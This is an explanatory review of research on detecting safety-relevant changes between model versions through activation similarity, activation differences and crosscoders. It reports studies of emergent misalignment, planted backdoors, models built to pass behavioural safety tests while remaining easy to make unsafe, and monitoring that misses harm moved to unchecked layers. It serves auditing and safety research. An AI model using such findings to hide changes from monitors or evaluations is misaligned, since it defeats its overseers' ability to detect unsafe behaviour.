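The sampling argument assumed that an update leaves the activations on all other inputs unchanged, but real training often changes those too. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow subject changed its activations even on unrelated text.

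They examined 33 fine-tuned models based on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All were model organisms, which researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test whether a method finds it. Twenty were trained on invented documents containing false facts, such as bad instructions for baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice, and six were trained to play a game in which they had to hide a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training data consisting only of number sequences.

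The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, is simple:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all the samples, which gives one vector for each of the five positions.
4. Translate these vectors into words, using existing techniques that find the tokens a vector makes more likely.
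5. Add a scaled-up copy of each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and see what it writes.

Depending on the models, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. For the cat-loving model, the related tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the vector, the model worked cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

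Minder and colleagues tested how useful this was by giving the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also send five prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Identified the broad purpose (grade 2 or higher) | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
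| Activation results, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

With a weaker agent, the gap was even wider, at 97 per cent with the activation results and five prompts compared with 12 per cent with 50 prompts alone. But grade 2 is a low standard. For the false facts, the agent only had to identify the rough topic, and it usually missed many of the details.

The researchers think that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them slightly better by representing "cake" on every input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models. Predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them, as expected if the traces came from overfitting. The result for the third, a Gemma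 model, was unclear, possibly because fine-tuning had changed its representations so much that any replacement was disruptive.

### Why the scores miss these traces

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations by roughly the same vector for every input. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance normally centre the activations first, which removes this shift. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation and changed nothing else, all three measures would indicate a perfect match.

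The Activation Difference Lens averages the differences between the two models' activations over many texts, which preserves the shared shift and cancels out much of the rest. Suppose that fine-tuning moves every activation by 5 per cent of its length in one shared direction, and also by 20 per cent in a random direction that differs from text to text. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the random parts by a factor of about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$, to 0.2 per cent. The shared shift stays at 5 per cent, 25 times as large as what remains of the random parts. Unlike a similarity score, the resulting vector also has a direction, which researchers can translate into words.

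The study is a partial answer to the sampling argument, since a developer may be able to detect a change without finding an input that triggers the behaviour. But it supports examining activation differences directly, and gives no reason to trust a high similarity score. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends this approach by trying to describe such differences in sentences.

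### When the traces fade

The method depends on the shared shift, so it should fail when training doesn't produce one. Minder and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary text into the 40,000 documents they used to implant false facts. Adding only 4,000 ordinary samples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2. With twice as much ordinary text as false-fact documents, adding the vector had almost no effect on what the models wrote. Mixing also made the Llama model less likely to learn the false facts, but the other two models learned them nearly as well as they had without it.

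When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the training of the models that had learned from harmful advice, the traces weakened but the harmful behaviour persisted, so a weaker trace does not mean a safer model. Even then, the agent did better with the activation results than without them.

Broad training left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues compared three models with their chat versions, which had received general training on conversations, and found no clear signal beyond a handful of Chinese tokens in one of them. Models trained on images from a single field, such as medicine or food, fell between the chat versions and the narrowly fine-tuned models. The researchers conclude that strong traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning. A typical version update uses varied data for many purposes at once, so it probably resembles the chat training more than narrow fine-tuning.

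The researchers also compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the fine-tuning. The agent still identified the false facts about as often as before. A short, narrow phase of training at the end of a broad update might therefore be visible.

The traces also appear in the models' outputs. Minder and colleagues found that the tokens became more relevant in deeper layers and were most relevant at the last. *Diff Mining* uses only the scores each model gives to possible next tokens. It runs both models on unrelated text and lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. On models with deliberately implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about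 a third of the biases. If this holds more widely, a developer may learn as much from full output probabilities as from activations.

Most of the 33 models also showed their new behaviour or knowledge quite openly, without needing a rare trigger. The evidence is less favourable for conditional behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text detects a hidden behaviour only if the behaviour leaves a trace there, which it may not. Even a clear difference may not reveal its cause. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* points out that comparing a base model with its chat version can't distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of the later training.

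A developer studying its own update also has less to gain from these traces than an outside auditor, because it already knows that it trained the model on documents about cakes. The cat-loving model is the most relevant case for a developer, because nobody could have guessed its preference by reading the training data. The agent identified that preference from the activation differences without prompting the model, but this was the only model of its kind in the study.

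## Does similarity predict safety-relevant behaviour in models that have been tested?

Few studies compare a similarity score with how often models refuse harmful requests, deceive, flatter or give dangerous advice. Studies of representational similarity mostly measure behaviour by accuracy, while studies of unsafe behaviour mostly use tools other than similarity scores, such as linear probes. No published study appears to compare CKA, Procrustes distance or neighbour overlap with rates of deception or sycophancy across successive versions of a model.

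*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides the most direct positive result. It reports that, across 380 pairs of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), pairs with similar representations of harmless prompts consistently shared safeguard failures, though some dissimilar pairs did too. The study measured similarity by neighbour overlap, and used harmless prompts so that the score would not depend on how the models handle sensitive requests. Like the HANS result for BERT, this suggests that similarity on one kind of input can be informative about behaviour on another. But each model appears in many pairs, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 380 independent tests.

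Two models that share a weakness may still differ in their tendency to misbehave unprompted. Both may fail under the same pressure, for example, while only one gives dangerous medical advice to a user who asks an ordinary question. A developer arguing for behavioural continuity has to rule out this kind of difference as well. If similar models share weaknesses, a high similarity score also suggests that the new version has inherited the old version's weaknesses, including any that nobody has found.

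Evidence on other kinds of behaviour is mixed. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* considered whether language models with similar representations cooperated more in games only because they made similar choices. After allowing for similar choices, representational similarity still predicted the outcome in two games but not in a third.

The answer can also depend on the similarity measure. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared how 14 models internally arrange 75 behaviours, and checked whether more capable pairs of models were more alike. The rank correlation between capability and similarity was 0.68 for representational similarity analysis, 0.40 for neighbour overlap and −0.38 for CKA. This test concerned capability rather than safety, but a developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported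 either that similarity clearly rose with capability or that it did not.

### Harmless training that weakened refusals

The experiment closest to a version update measured CKA and harmful behaviour in the same models, before and after fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful. The 3-billion-parameter model complied with 10.0 per cent of 300 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 20.3 per cent after. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent. Both models' reasoning scores stayed roughly level.

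The researchers computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models at every layer, once on the 300 harmful requests and once on 300 harmless ones. These are some of the results, with layers numbered from 0:

| Model and layer | CKA on harmless requests | CKA on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.989 | 0.976 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.920 | 0.819 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.472 | 0.459 |
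| 7B, layer 17 | 0.853 | 0.780 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.576 | 0.674 |

Zhu and colleagues divided the loss of similarity on harmful requests by the loss on harmless ones to find the layers where fine-tuning had affected safety in particular. At layer 23 of the smaller model, the ratio was about 2.3 (0.181 / 0.080). The loss of CKA similarity therefore depended on the type of request, and the layers identified this way were useful later in the study. But the ratio was almost as high at layer 6, where both losses were so small that the researchers treated them as noise. In the last layers of the larger model, the activations changed more on harmless requests than on harmful ones.

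A developer who compared the two versions on harmless prompts could have reported a CKA of 0.99 at layer 6 of the smaller model, even though the update doubled the rate of harmful answers. At layer 23, the CKA would still have been 0.92.

The scores don't show whether CKA can distinguish a harmful update from a safe one. Qwen2.5-14B went through similar training without becoming less safe, but Zhu and colleagues focused their analysis of representations on the two models that did. The harmful prompts are also less varied than the harmless ones, because they all come from a single safety test while the harmless ones cover many subjects. Less varied inputs tend to lower CKA, as the competition with dog photographs showed, and this could explain part of the gap. With only 300 prompts and more than 2,000 neurons per layer, all the scores may be somewhat too high.

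A more targeted measure was more closely related to behaviour. In the original model, the researchers found the average difference between activations for a refusal and for a compliant answer, then measured how far fine-tuning had moved each prompt's activations along that direction. They report that responses tended to become less safe the further a prompt's activations moved away from refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.48 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger one. These correlations cover only the roughly 100 prompts per model on which the harmfulness rating changed, and they account for only about 23 and 8 per cent of the variation in the rankings. However, the measure gives a value for each prompt, while CKA gives a single number for the whole set and can't identify which prompts are affected.

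Zhu and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty for movement along the refusal direction. In the smaller model, penalizing layers 20 to 26 reduced the average movement there to almost zero, but the model still complied with 18.7 per cent of the harmful requests. The movement had continued in later layers. When the penalty covered layers 19 to 32, compliance returned to 10.0 per cent. A developer who checked only layers 20 to 26 after the first attempt would have found little movement along the refusal direction, although most of the harm remained.

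### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training on bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they trained it to write insecure code. In a later experiment at OpenAI, a copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

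Emergent misalignment is a good test case for similarity measures because researchers can build matched pairs of models that differ greatly in safety. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on the correct and incorrect answers. The copies started with the same weights and were trained on the same questions, so differences between them should come mainly from the quality of the answers. Training on incorrect answers from any of the eight subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not.

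Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, built similar pairs from four open-weight models, with 5,400 training examples in each of three subjects. This is how often the badly trained copies gave misaligned answers:

| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.92% | 23.75% | 27.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.74% | 21.25% | 26.67% |
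| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | 16.67% | 18.75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.00% | 25.42% | 27.08% |

The copies trained on good answers never exceeded 0.42 per cent. The rates come from eight open-ended questions, each asked 30 times, and another language model judged the answers, so they may not apply to ordinary conversations. The researchers also used a single random seed, so small differences between the models mean little. The gap between good and bad copies is much too large for these limitations to explain.

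The change in the weights can be very small. Vetter and colleagues cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters. An adapter leaves the original weights $W$ as they are and adds a small trained matrix to them. In a rank-1 adapter, this matrix is the product of one column and one row:

$$W'=W+ab^{\top}.$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$. If $x$ is the row of numbers entering the layer, the adapter changes the output by $(x\cdot a)\,b^{\top}$. This change always lies along $b$, though its size varies between inputs.

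A change like this may hardly affect a similarity score. Suppose it adds one component to a layer's activations that is uncorrelated with the existing ones and lies in a direction the layer did not previously use. This is the reverse of deleting a component, so the same formulas apply. If the new component's variance is 1 per cent of the existing total and the participation ratio is 100, CKA is 0.995 and the squared Procrustes distance is about 0.01. Later layers could amplify the difference, so their similarity scores might be lower.

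No published study appears to report CKA for matched good and bad fine-tunes of this kind. The Activation Difference Lens found traces of training on harmful advice, but it doesn't produce a similarity score. Using CKA to compare each fine-tuned copy with the original model should be inexpensive, since the four models and the training examples that Vetter and colleagues used are available to other researchers. If the good and bad copies both scored 0.98, a developer could not use that score to rule out emergent misalignment.

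### The size of a change and its importance for safety

Research on emergent misalignment has mostly looked for particular internal features instead of measuring overall similarity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations down into a large set of features, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million latents, and they searched these as follows:

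1. Run GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average activation rose, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Steer the model with each candidate, which means adding the latent's direction to the activations while the model writes.
4. Keep the latents that have the strongest effect on misalignment.

This left ten latents. Steering towards them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them made the misaligned copies behave better. The one with the strongest effect was what the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent. It ranked tenth by rise in activation, and the nine latents ranked above it had less control over the behaviour.

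The toxic persona latent is also the best evidence so far that examining a model's internals can add to output tests. The average increase in its activation separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, and it sometimes indicated misalignment before the researchers' tests of a model's answers did. But the researchers chose the latent by studying misaligned models, so its success on those models partly reflects how they chose it. Other kinds of misbehaviour might involve different latents.

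Vetter and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the size of a change and its effect. They compared each badly trained model with its well-trained counterpart and examined the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most of these had no evident connection with alignment and responded to things like conversation structure, particular tokens or prompt layout. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language fell.

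The researchers read descriptions of the latents, chose about 30 per model that looked relevant, and steered the well-trained models with them. A fifth of these latents caused emergent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for fine-tuning. A latent's rank by size of change did not correlate with its effect. The researchers also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the 200 that had changed most. On average, these produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time, while the chosen latents averaged between 2.2 and 4.6 per cent in the three models for which they report this comparison.

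A larger internal change is therefore not necessarily more important for safety. This is a serious problem for CKA and Procrustes distance, because both measure how much the activations have changed overall. Most of the largest changes Vetter and colleagues found were irrelevant, even though they had two advantages that a developer assessing an update usually lacks. They had a well-trained counterpart for each bad model, which let them exclude changes due to the subject alone, and they used prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour.

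*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) gives further evidence that a few latents can matter greatly. To prevent emergent misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad advice while penalizing movement of a small, fixed set of latents in the direction associated with misalignment. This reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six subjects, with two random seeds. The model still learned to give the narrow bad advice almost as well as it did without the penalty. When training continued for much longer, however, the broader misbehaviour returned, apparently through other features or layers. A developer who monitored only the original latents might then miss it.

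Overall similarity can also stay high when a sparse autoencoder reveals much larger changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared activations before and after training using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. After training on logical inference, the similarity at layer 22 was 0.960 for the activations but 0.557 for the latents that a sparse autoencoder computed from them.

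Chopra interprets this as a substantial change that does not show in the activations. Some of the fall may come from the tool, since each latent switches off below a threshold and a slight change in the activations can turn it on or off. Comparing the result with the effect of equally large random changes would help separate the two explanations. The study also covered only one small model, used 100 test examples for most tasks, and did not measure CKA or behaviour.

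The same experiment still gives reason to worry about relying on overall similarity, because training the model to refuse harmful requests changed its activations less than training it on logic or mathematics did. At layer 22, cosine similarity was 0.980 after refusal training, 0.968 after mathematics and 0.960 after logic. Chopra tested each copy on text from its own task, so the three scores are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that changes in safety training would stand out.

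### Finding planted behaviour with CKA

CKA can help find a hidden behaviour if the comparison includes the inputs that trigger it. In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) consider a customer who pays two companies to train the same model and suspects that one of them has planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image.

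The customer doesn't know the trigger, so the method tries to reconstruct it. A program adjusts a pattern on ordinary images to minimise the CKA between the two models' representations and to shift the suspect model's outputs towards the kind of response a backdoor would produce. The customer then trains both models a little more on clean data. Clean training tends to weaken planted behaviour, so the method classifies the suspect model as having a backdoor if the pattern's success rate drops by more than 20 percentage points.

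CKA differed clearly between clean and backdoored models in the deeper layers. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, the first-layer scores were 0.974 for clean models and 0.945 for backdoored ones, while the fourth-layer scores were 0.872 and 0.427. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the fourth-layer scores were 0.795 for clean models and 0.314 for backdoored ones. The method also worked better with CKA than with CCA, SVCCA or cosine similarity.

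For each type of attack, the researchers tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored copies of ResNet-18. They also tested ten clean and ten backdoored copies each of CLIP and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The full method detected 90 to 100 per cent of the backdoors in these tests and wrongly flagged at most 10 per cent of the clean models. In a separate set of tests without the extra training step, it wrongly flagged 10 to 30 per cent of clean models. A low CKA on a reconstructed trigger was therefore not enough to show that a model had a backdoor.

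The paper also presents a theorem according to which CKA strongly correlates with how consistently two models perform. As a general claim, this conflicts with the BERT experiments, in which CKA was sometimes unrelated to differences in accuracy. The detection results don't depend on the theorem, but they only show that CKA can be useful on inputs that a program found by searching for ones that make two models diverge. This is almost the opposite of computing CKA on a sample of ordinary prompts.

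A developer could in principle run the same search on two versions of its own model. But the experiments all used images, and text is harder to search this way. The experiments also compared models from independent training runs. If version B inherited a hidden behaviour from version A, their activations might match even on the trigger, and the comparison could miss the behaviour.

### Models that match in behaviour but not inside

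Output tests can give two models the same result even when one is much easier to make unsafe. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built such models from three open-weight ones with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The altered models refused harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and the other output tests showed no consistent difference. Yet a small disturbance to their internal activations made them comply far more often than the originals did.

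A check of the activations also failed to detect the alteration. The researchers trained a linear probe on each original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, then applied it to the altered model. The probe worked equally well on both. A probe is not a similarity score, so CKA might still have detected the alteration, but the result shows that examining activations can miss a safety-relevant difference.

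Jiang and colleagues aimed to show that such models can exist and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. Their findings matter most for open-weight models, because users of an ordinary chatbot can't access its activations.

Some evidence suggests that a model's training history can unintentionally leave similar differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of small networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks reached matching accuracy, but their representations remained measurably different. They also gave different answers on about 3 per cent of inputs, so their behaviour differed despite their matching accuracy.

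*DANGERLENS* (2026) compared versions of language models that had different earlier training but the same final safety training. The versions refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate, but differed in how accessible hazardous concepts were inside them and in how they responded to later harmful training. Two versions with the same refusal rate may therefore react differently when a developer next trains them.

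## How does a crosscoder compare two models?

A crosscoder, unlike a similarity score, breaks both versions' activations down into one shared list of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They designed it to follow features across the layers of one model, then found that it could also compare two models.

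A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder, the tool researchers used to find the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o. Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumptions that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that a layer can represent many more concepts than it has neurons because only a few concepts are active on any one input. The autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from its dictionary of latents, and each latent's weight is called its activation.

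### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder compares version A with version B as follows:

1. Run both versions on the same text and record their activations at one layer. For each token, this gives a list of numbers $x^A$ from version A and another, $x^B$, from version B.
2. Combine the two lists into a single activation for each latent $j$. The encoder weights $e_j^A$ and $e_j^B$ and the constant $c_j$ are learned, and negative results become zero:

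$$f_j=\max\left(0,\;e_j^A\cdot x^A+e_j^B\cdot x^B+c_j\right)$$

3. Rebuild each version's activations from the same latent activations, but with a separate set of directions for each version:

$$\hat{x}^A=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^A+b^A,\qquad \hat{x}^B=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^B+b^B$$

4. Adjust all the weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over the training text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x^A-\hat{x}^A\rVert^2+\lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)$$

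The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is a sparsity penalty. Each active latent adds to it, so training pushes the crosscoder to use as few as possible. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise shrink it by making every $f_j$ tiny and every direction very long.

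In a comment on Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), one reader describes a crosscoder as an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two lists of activations joined end to end. However, the two methods differ in an important way, because they calculate the penalty differently. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in version B and 0.1 in version A. An ordinary autoencoder would treat the pair as one long direction, with length $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}\approx1.005$, while a crosscoder adds the two lengths to get 1.1. Removing the short direction therefore lowers this total by 0.1 in a crosscoder but only 0.005 in an ordinary autoencoder. The crosscoder's penalty is meant to encourage the removal of short directions, because this produces latents that belong to only one model.

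Training a crosscoder takes fairly little compute for a small model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using a dictionary of 73,728 latents. Training took about ten hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to collect the activations. Lindsey and colleagues used a million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, as *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) does with two small models.

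### Sorting the latents

If version A has no use for a latent, its direction $d_j^A$ should shrink towards zero. Minder and colleagues therefore sort latents by the relative length of their two directions:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert-\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert,\lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A latent is old-only if $\Delta_j$ is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and new-only if it is between 0.9 and 1. (In the paper, the first and last groups are called "base-only" and "chat-only", after the models compared.) A value of 0.9 means the old version's direction is one-fifth as long as the new one's, so a latent can be new-only even if the old version also has a direction for it. In a shared latent, the shorter direction is at least four-fifths as long as the longer one.

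These cut-offs are conventions. Kissane and colleagues, for example, count latents between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. Some researchers also use a different formula, which divides one direction's length by the sum of both. A latent at 0.9 on the scale above would be at 0.83 under that formula, so a cut-off is hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the formula. With the loss described above, Minder and colleagues found 1,437 old-only, 53,569 shared and 3,176 new-only latents in the Gemma comparison. About a fifth of the dictionary fell outside all three groups.

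### Finding out what a latent does

The sorting produces a list of numbered latents with no descriptions. To interpret one, Minder and colleagues collected passages that activated it at five levels of strength, from very weak to nearly maximal. They guessed what the passages had in common and wrote new examples to test the guess. One latent responded strongly to "What is the current Gold price?" but not at all to "What determines the current Gold price?" This fits the explanation that the latent detects requests for information the model can't access, and makes it unlikely that it responds to gold in general.

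Thousands of latents are too many to examine by hand, so the researchers also had a language model describe them. They tested each description on new passages, some that activated the latent and some that were similar in meaning but didn't. Even a vague description could rule out random passages, so using similar ones makes the test harder.

A good description still doesn't prove that the latent affects what the model does. Researchers test this by steering. For a latent with maximum activation $m_j$, Minder and colleagues changed the new version's activations on the user's message to

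$$x^B+\alpha\,m_j\,d_j^B,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and then let the model answer. When they steered with a latent for harmful requests at $\alpha=1$, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese, citing safety, although it went on to give some general information. A latent for stereotypes needed $\alpha=5$ for the best effect. At that strength the change is five times the largest the researchers had observed on their validation text, so the result is weaker evidence about what the latent does in normal use.

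*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026), which modifies the crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, adds two useful checks. One is to subtract the direction as well as add it, to see whether the behaviour weakens. The other is to steer the old model with the latent. If the old model then shows the behaviour too, it already had the capacity, and fine-tuning may only have made it easier to trigger. This matters for a developer that relies on the old version's safety record, which could be clean even though that version was capable of the behaviour.

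### Two ways to mislabel a shared latent

The penalty on direction lengths can make a shared latent look new. Minder and colleagues call one form of this error complete shrinkage. Suppose that a latent has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, and that an accurate reconstruction of version A needs a direction of length $c$. The crosscoder chooses a length $d$ that minimises

$$(c-d)^2+p\,d,$$

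where $p$ is the penalty per unit of length. The slope of this expression is $-2(c-d)+p$, which is zero when

$$d=c-\frac{p}{2}.$$

If the result is negative, the best length is zero. With $p=0.2$, every direction is 0.1 too short. A latent that should contribute 0.1 to version A and 0.12 to version B therefore gets lengths of 0 and 0.02. Its $\Delta_j$ is 1, so the crosscoder labels it new-only, although the correct lengths would have given 0.58, which is in the shared range. A latent ten times as strong would get lengths of 0.9 and 1.1 and keep the right label, so the error mainly affects latents that contribute little to the old version.

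The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two separate latents. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in both versions and an activation of 3. A single shared latent adds a penalty of $3\times(1+1)=6$, before multiplying by $\lambda$. An old-only latent and a new-only latent with the same activation together add $3\times1+3\times1=6$. The reconstruction is the same in both cases, so the loss does not favor the correct description.

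Decoupling becomes more likely when the versions use a concept on overlapping but different texts. The clearest description would need three latents, one for the texts where both versions use the concept and one for each version's remaining texts. Two latents, one for each version, achieve the same loss and leave room in the dictionary for something else. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of old-only and new-only latents with almost the same direction. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. A developer should not dismiss such pairs as errors, because a familiar concept that becomes active in new situations can change behaviour.

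### Checking the labels

To find mislabelled latents, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a new-only latent's direction in version B and finds the multiple of it that best explains version A's activations:

$$\beta_j^A=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{\text{tokens}}\lVert\beta f_j\,d_j^B-x^A\rVert^2 .$$

It does the same for version B, then takes the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^A/\beta_j^B$. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to B, the new version, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about equally present in both. In a simplified case where the concept is either present at a fixed strength or absent, $\beta$ is that strength multiplied by the fraction of the latent's activations in which the concept is present. If the strength is the same in both versions but the concept is present in 90 per cent of those activations in B and 45 per cent in A, the ratio is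 0.5.

The same calculation can distinguish the two errors by locating the missing information. After shrinkage, this information is in the part of version A's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, whereas after decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because another latent supplied it.

Minder and colleagues counted a new-only latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6. They compared the original penalty, known as L1, with an alternative called BatchTopK:

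| New version | New-only, L1 | False, L1 | New-only, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

With the original penalty, between half and nearly all of the latents that appeared to be new were not. Lindsey and colleagues reported that latents fall into three clear groups, but Minder and colleagues conclude that this pattern comes from the loss function.

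The last two rows are the most relevant to version updates, because the older model in each pair had already been fine-tuned. BatchTopK found no new-only latents in either. A developer who reported only that count would miss signs of change in the medical comparison, where 13 latents had scaling ratios below 0.2 but didn't reach the 0.9 cut-off.

### Counting latents instead of penalizing them

BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active, and removes the penalty on their lengths. During training, the crosscoder processes a batch of $n$ inputs at a time and calculates

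$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)$$

for every latent on every input. It keeps the $n\times k$ largest values in the batch and sets the other activations to zero. With $k=100$, an average of 100 latents are active per input, but a complicated input can have more and a simple one fewer.

Because training no longer penalizes length, the latent in the shrinkage example can keep its correct lengths of 0.1 and 0.12. Decoupling also becomes less advantageous, because two latents take up two of the limited places on each input where both are active, while a shared latent would take up only one.

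Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ contributed most to the difference in behaviour, and found that they did in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. They added sets of latents to the old model's activations, ran the result through the new model's later layers, and measured the KL divergence between the output and the new model's own output. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap between the models over the first nine tokens of the answer, while the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

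BatchTopK still favours shared latents. If a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each version, its total benefit is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a new-only latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one version. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model to remove this bias. This produced more new-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine new-only latents did not rise.

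### Why exclusive latents can be hard to read

Even correctly labelled latents may be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), an informal research note from Anthropic, reports that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of these exclusive latents responded to apparently unrelated things, so they are little help in learning what an update changed.

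One proposed explanation for why exclusive latents combine several concepts is that latents compete for limited space in the dictionary. Suppose that a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in each version that uses it and adds 3 to the sparsity penalty. A shared latent then has a net benefit of $2\times(5-3)=4$, and an exclusive one has 2. If there are more concepts than places in the dictionary, shared latents take most of the places. An exclusive latent can compete only by being useful on more text, which it does by combining several concepts.

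Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known features. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones. With 700 features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were more active. Space was already tight in this second test, even though there were still more latents than features. The researchers say that even their largest dictionaries for real language models fall far short of covering everything the model represents.

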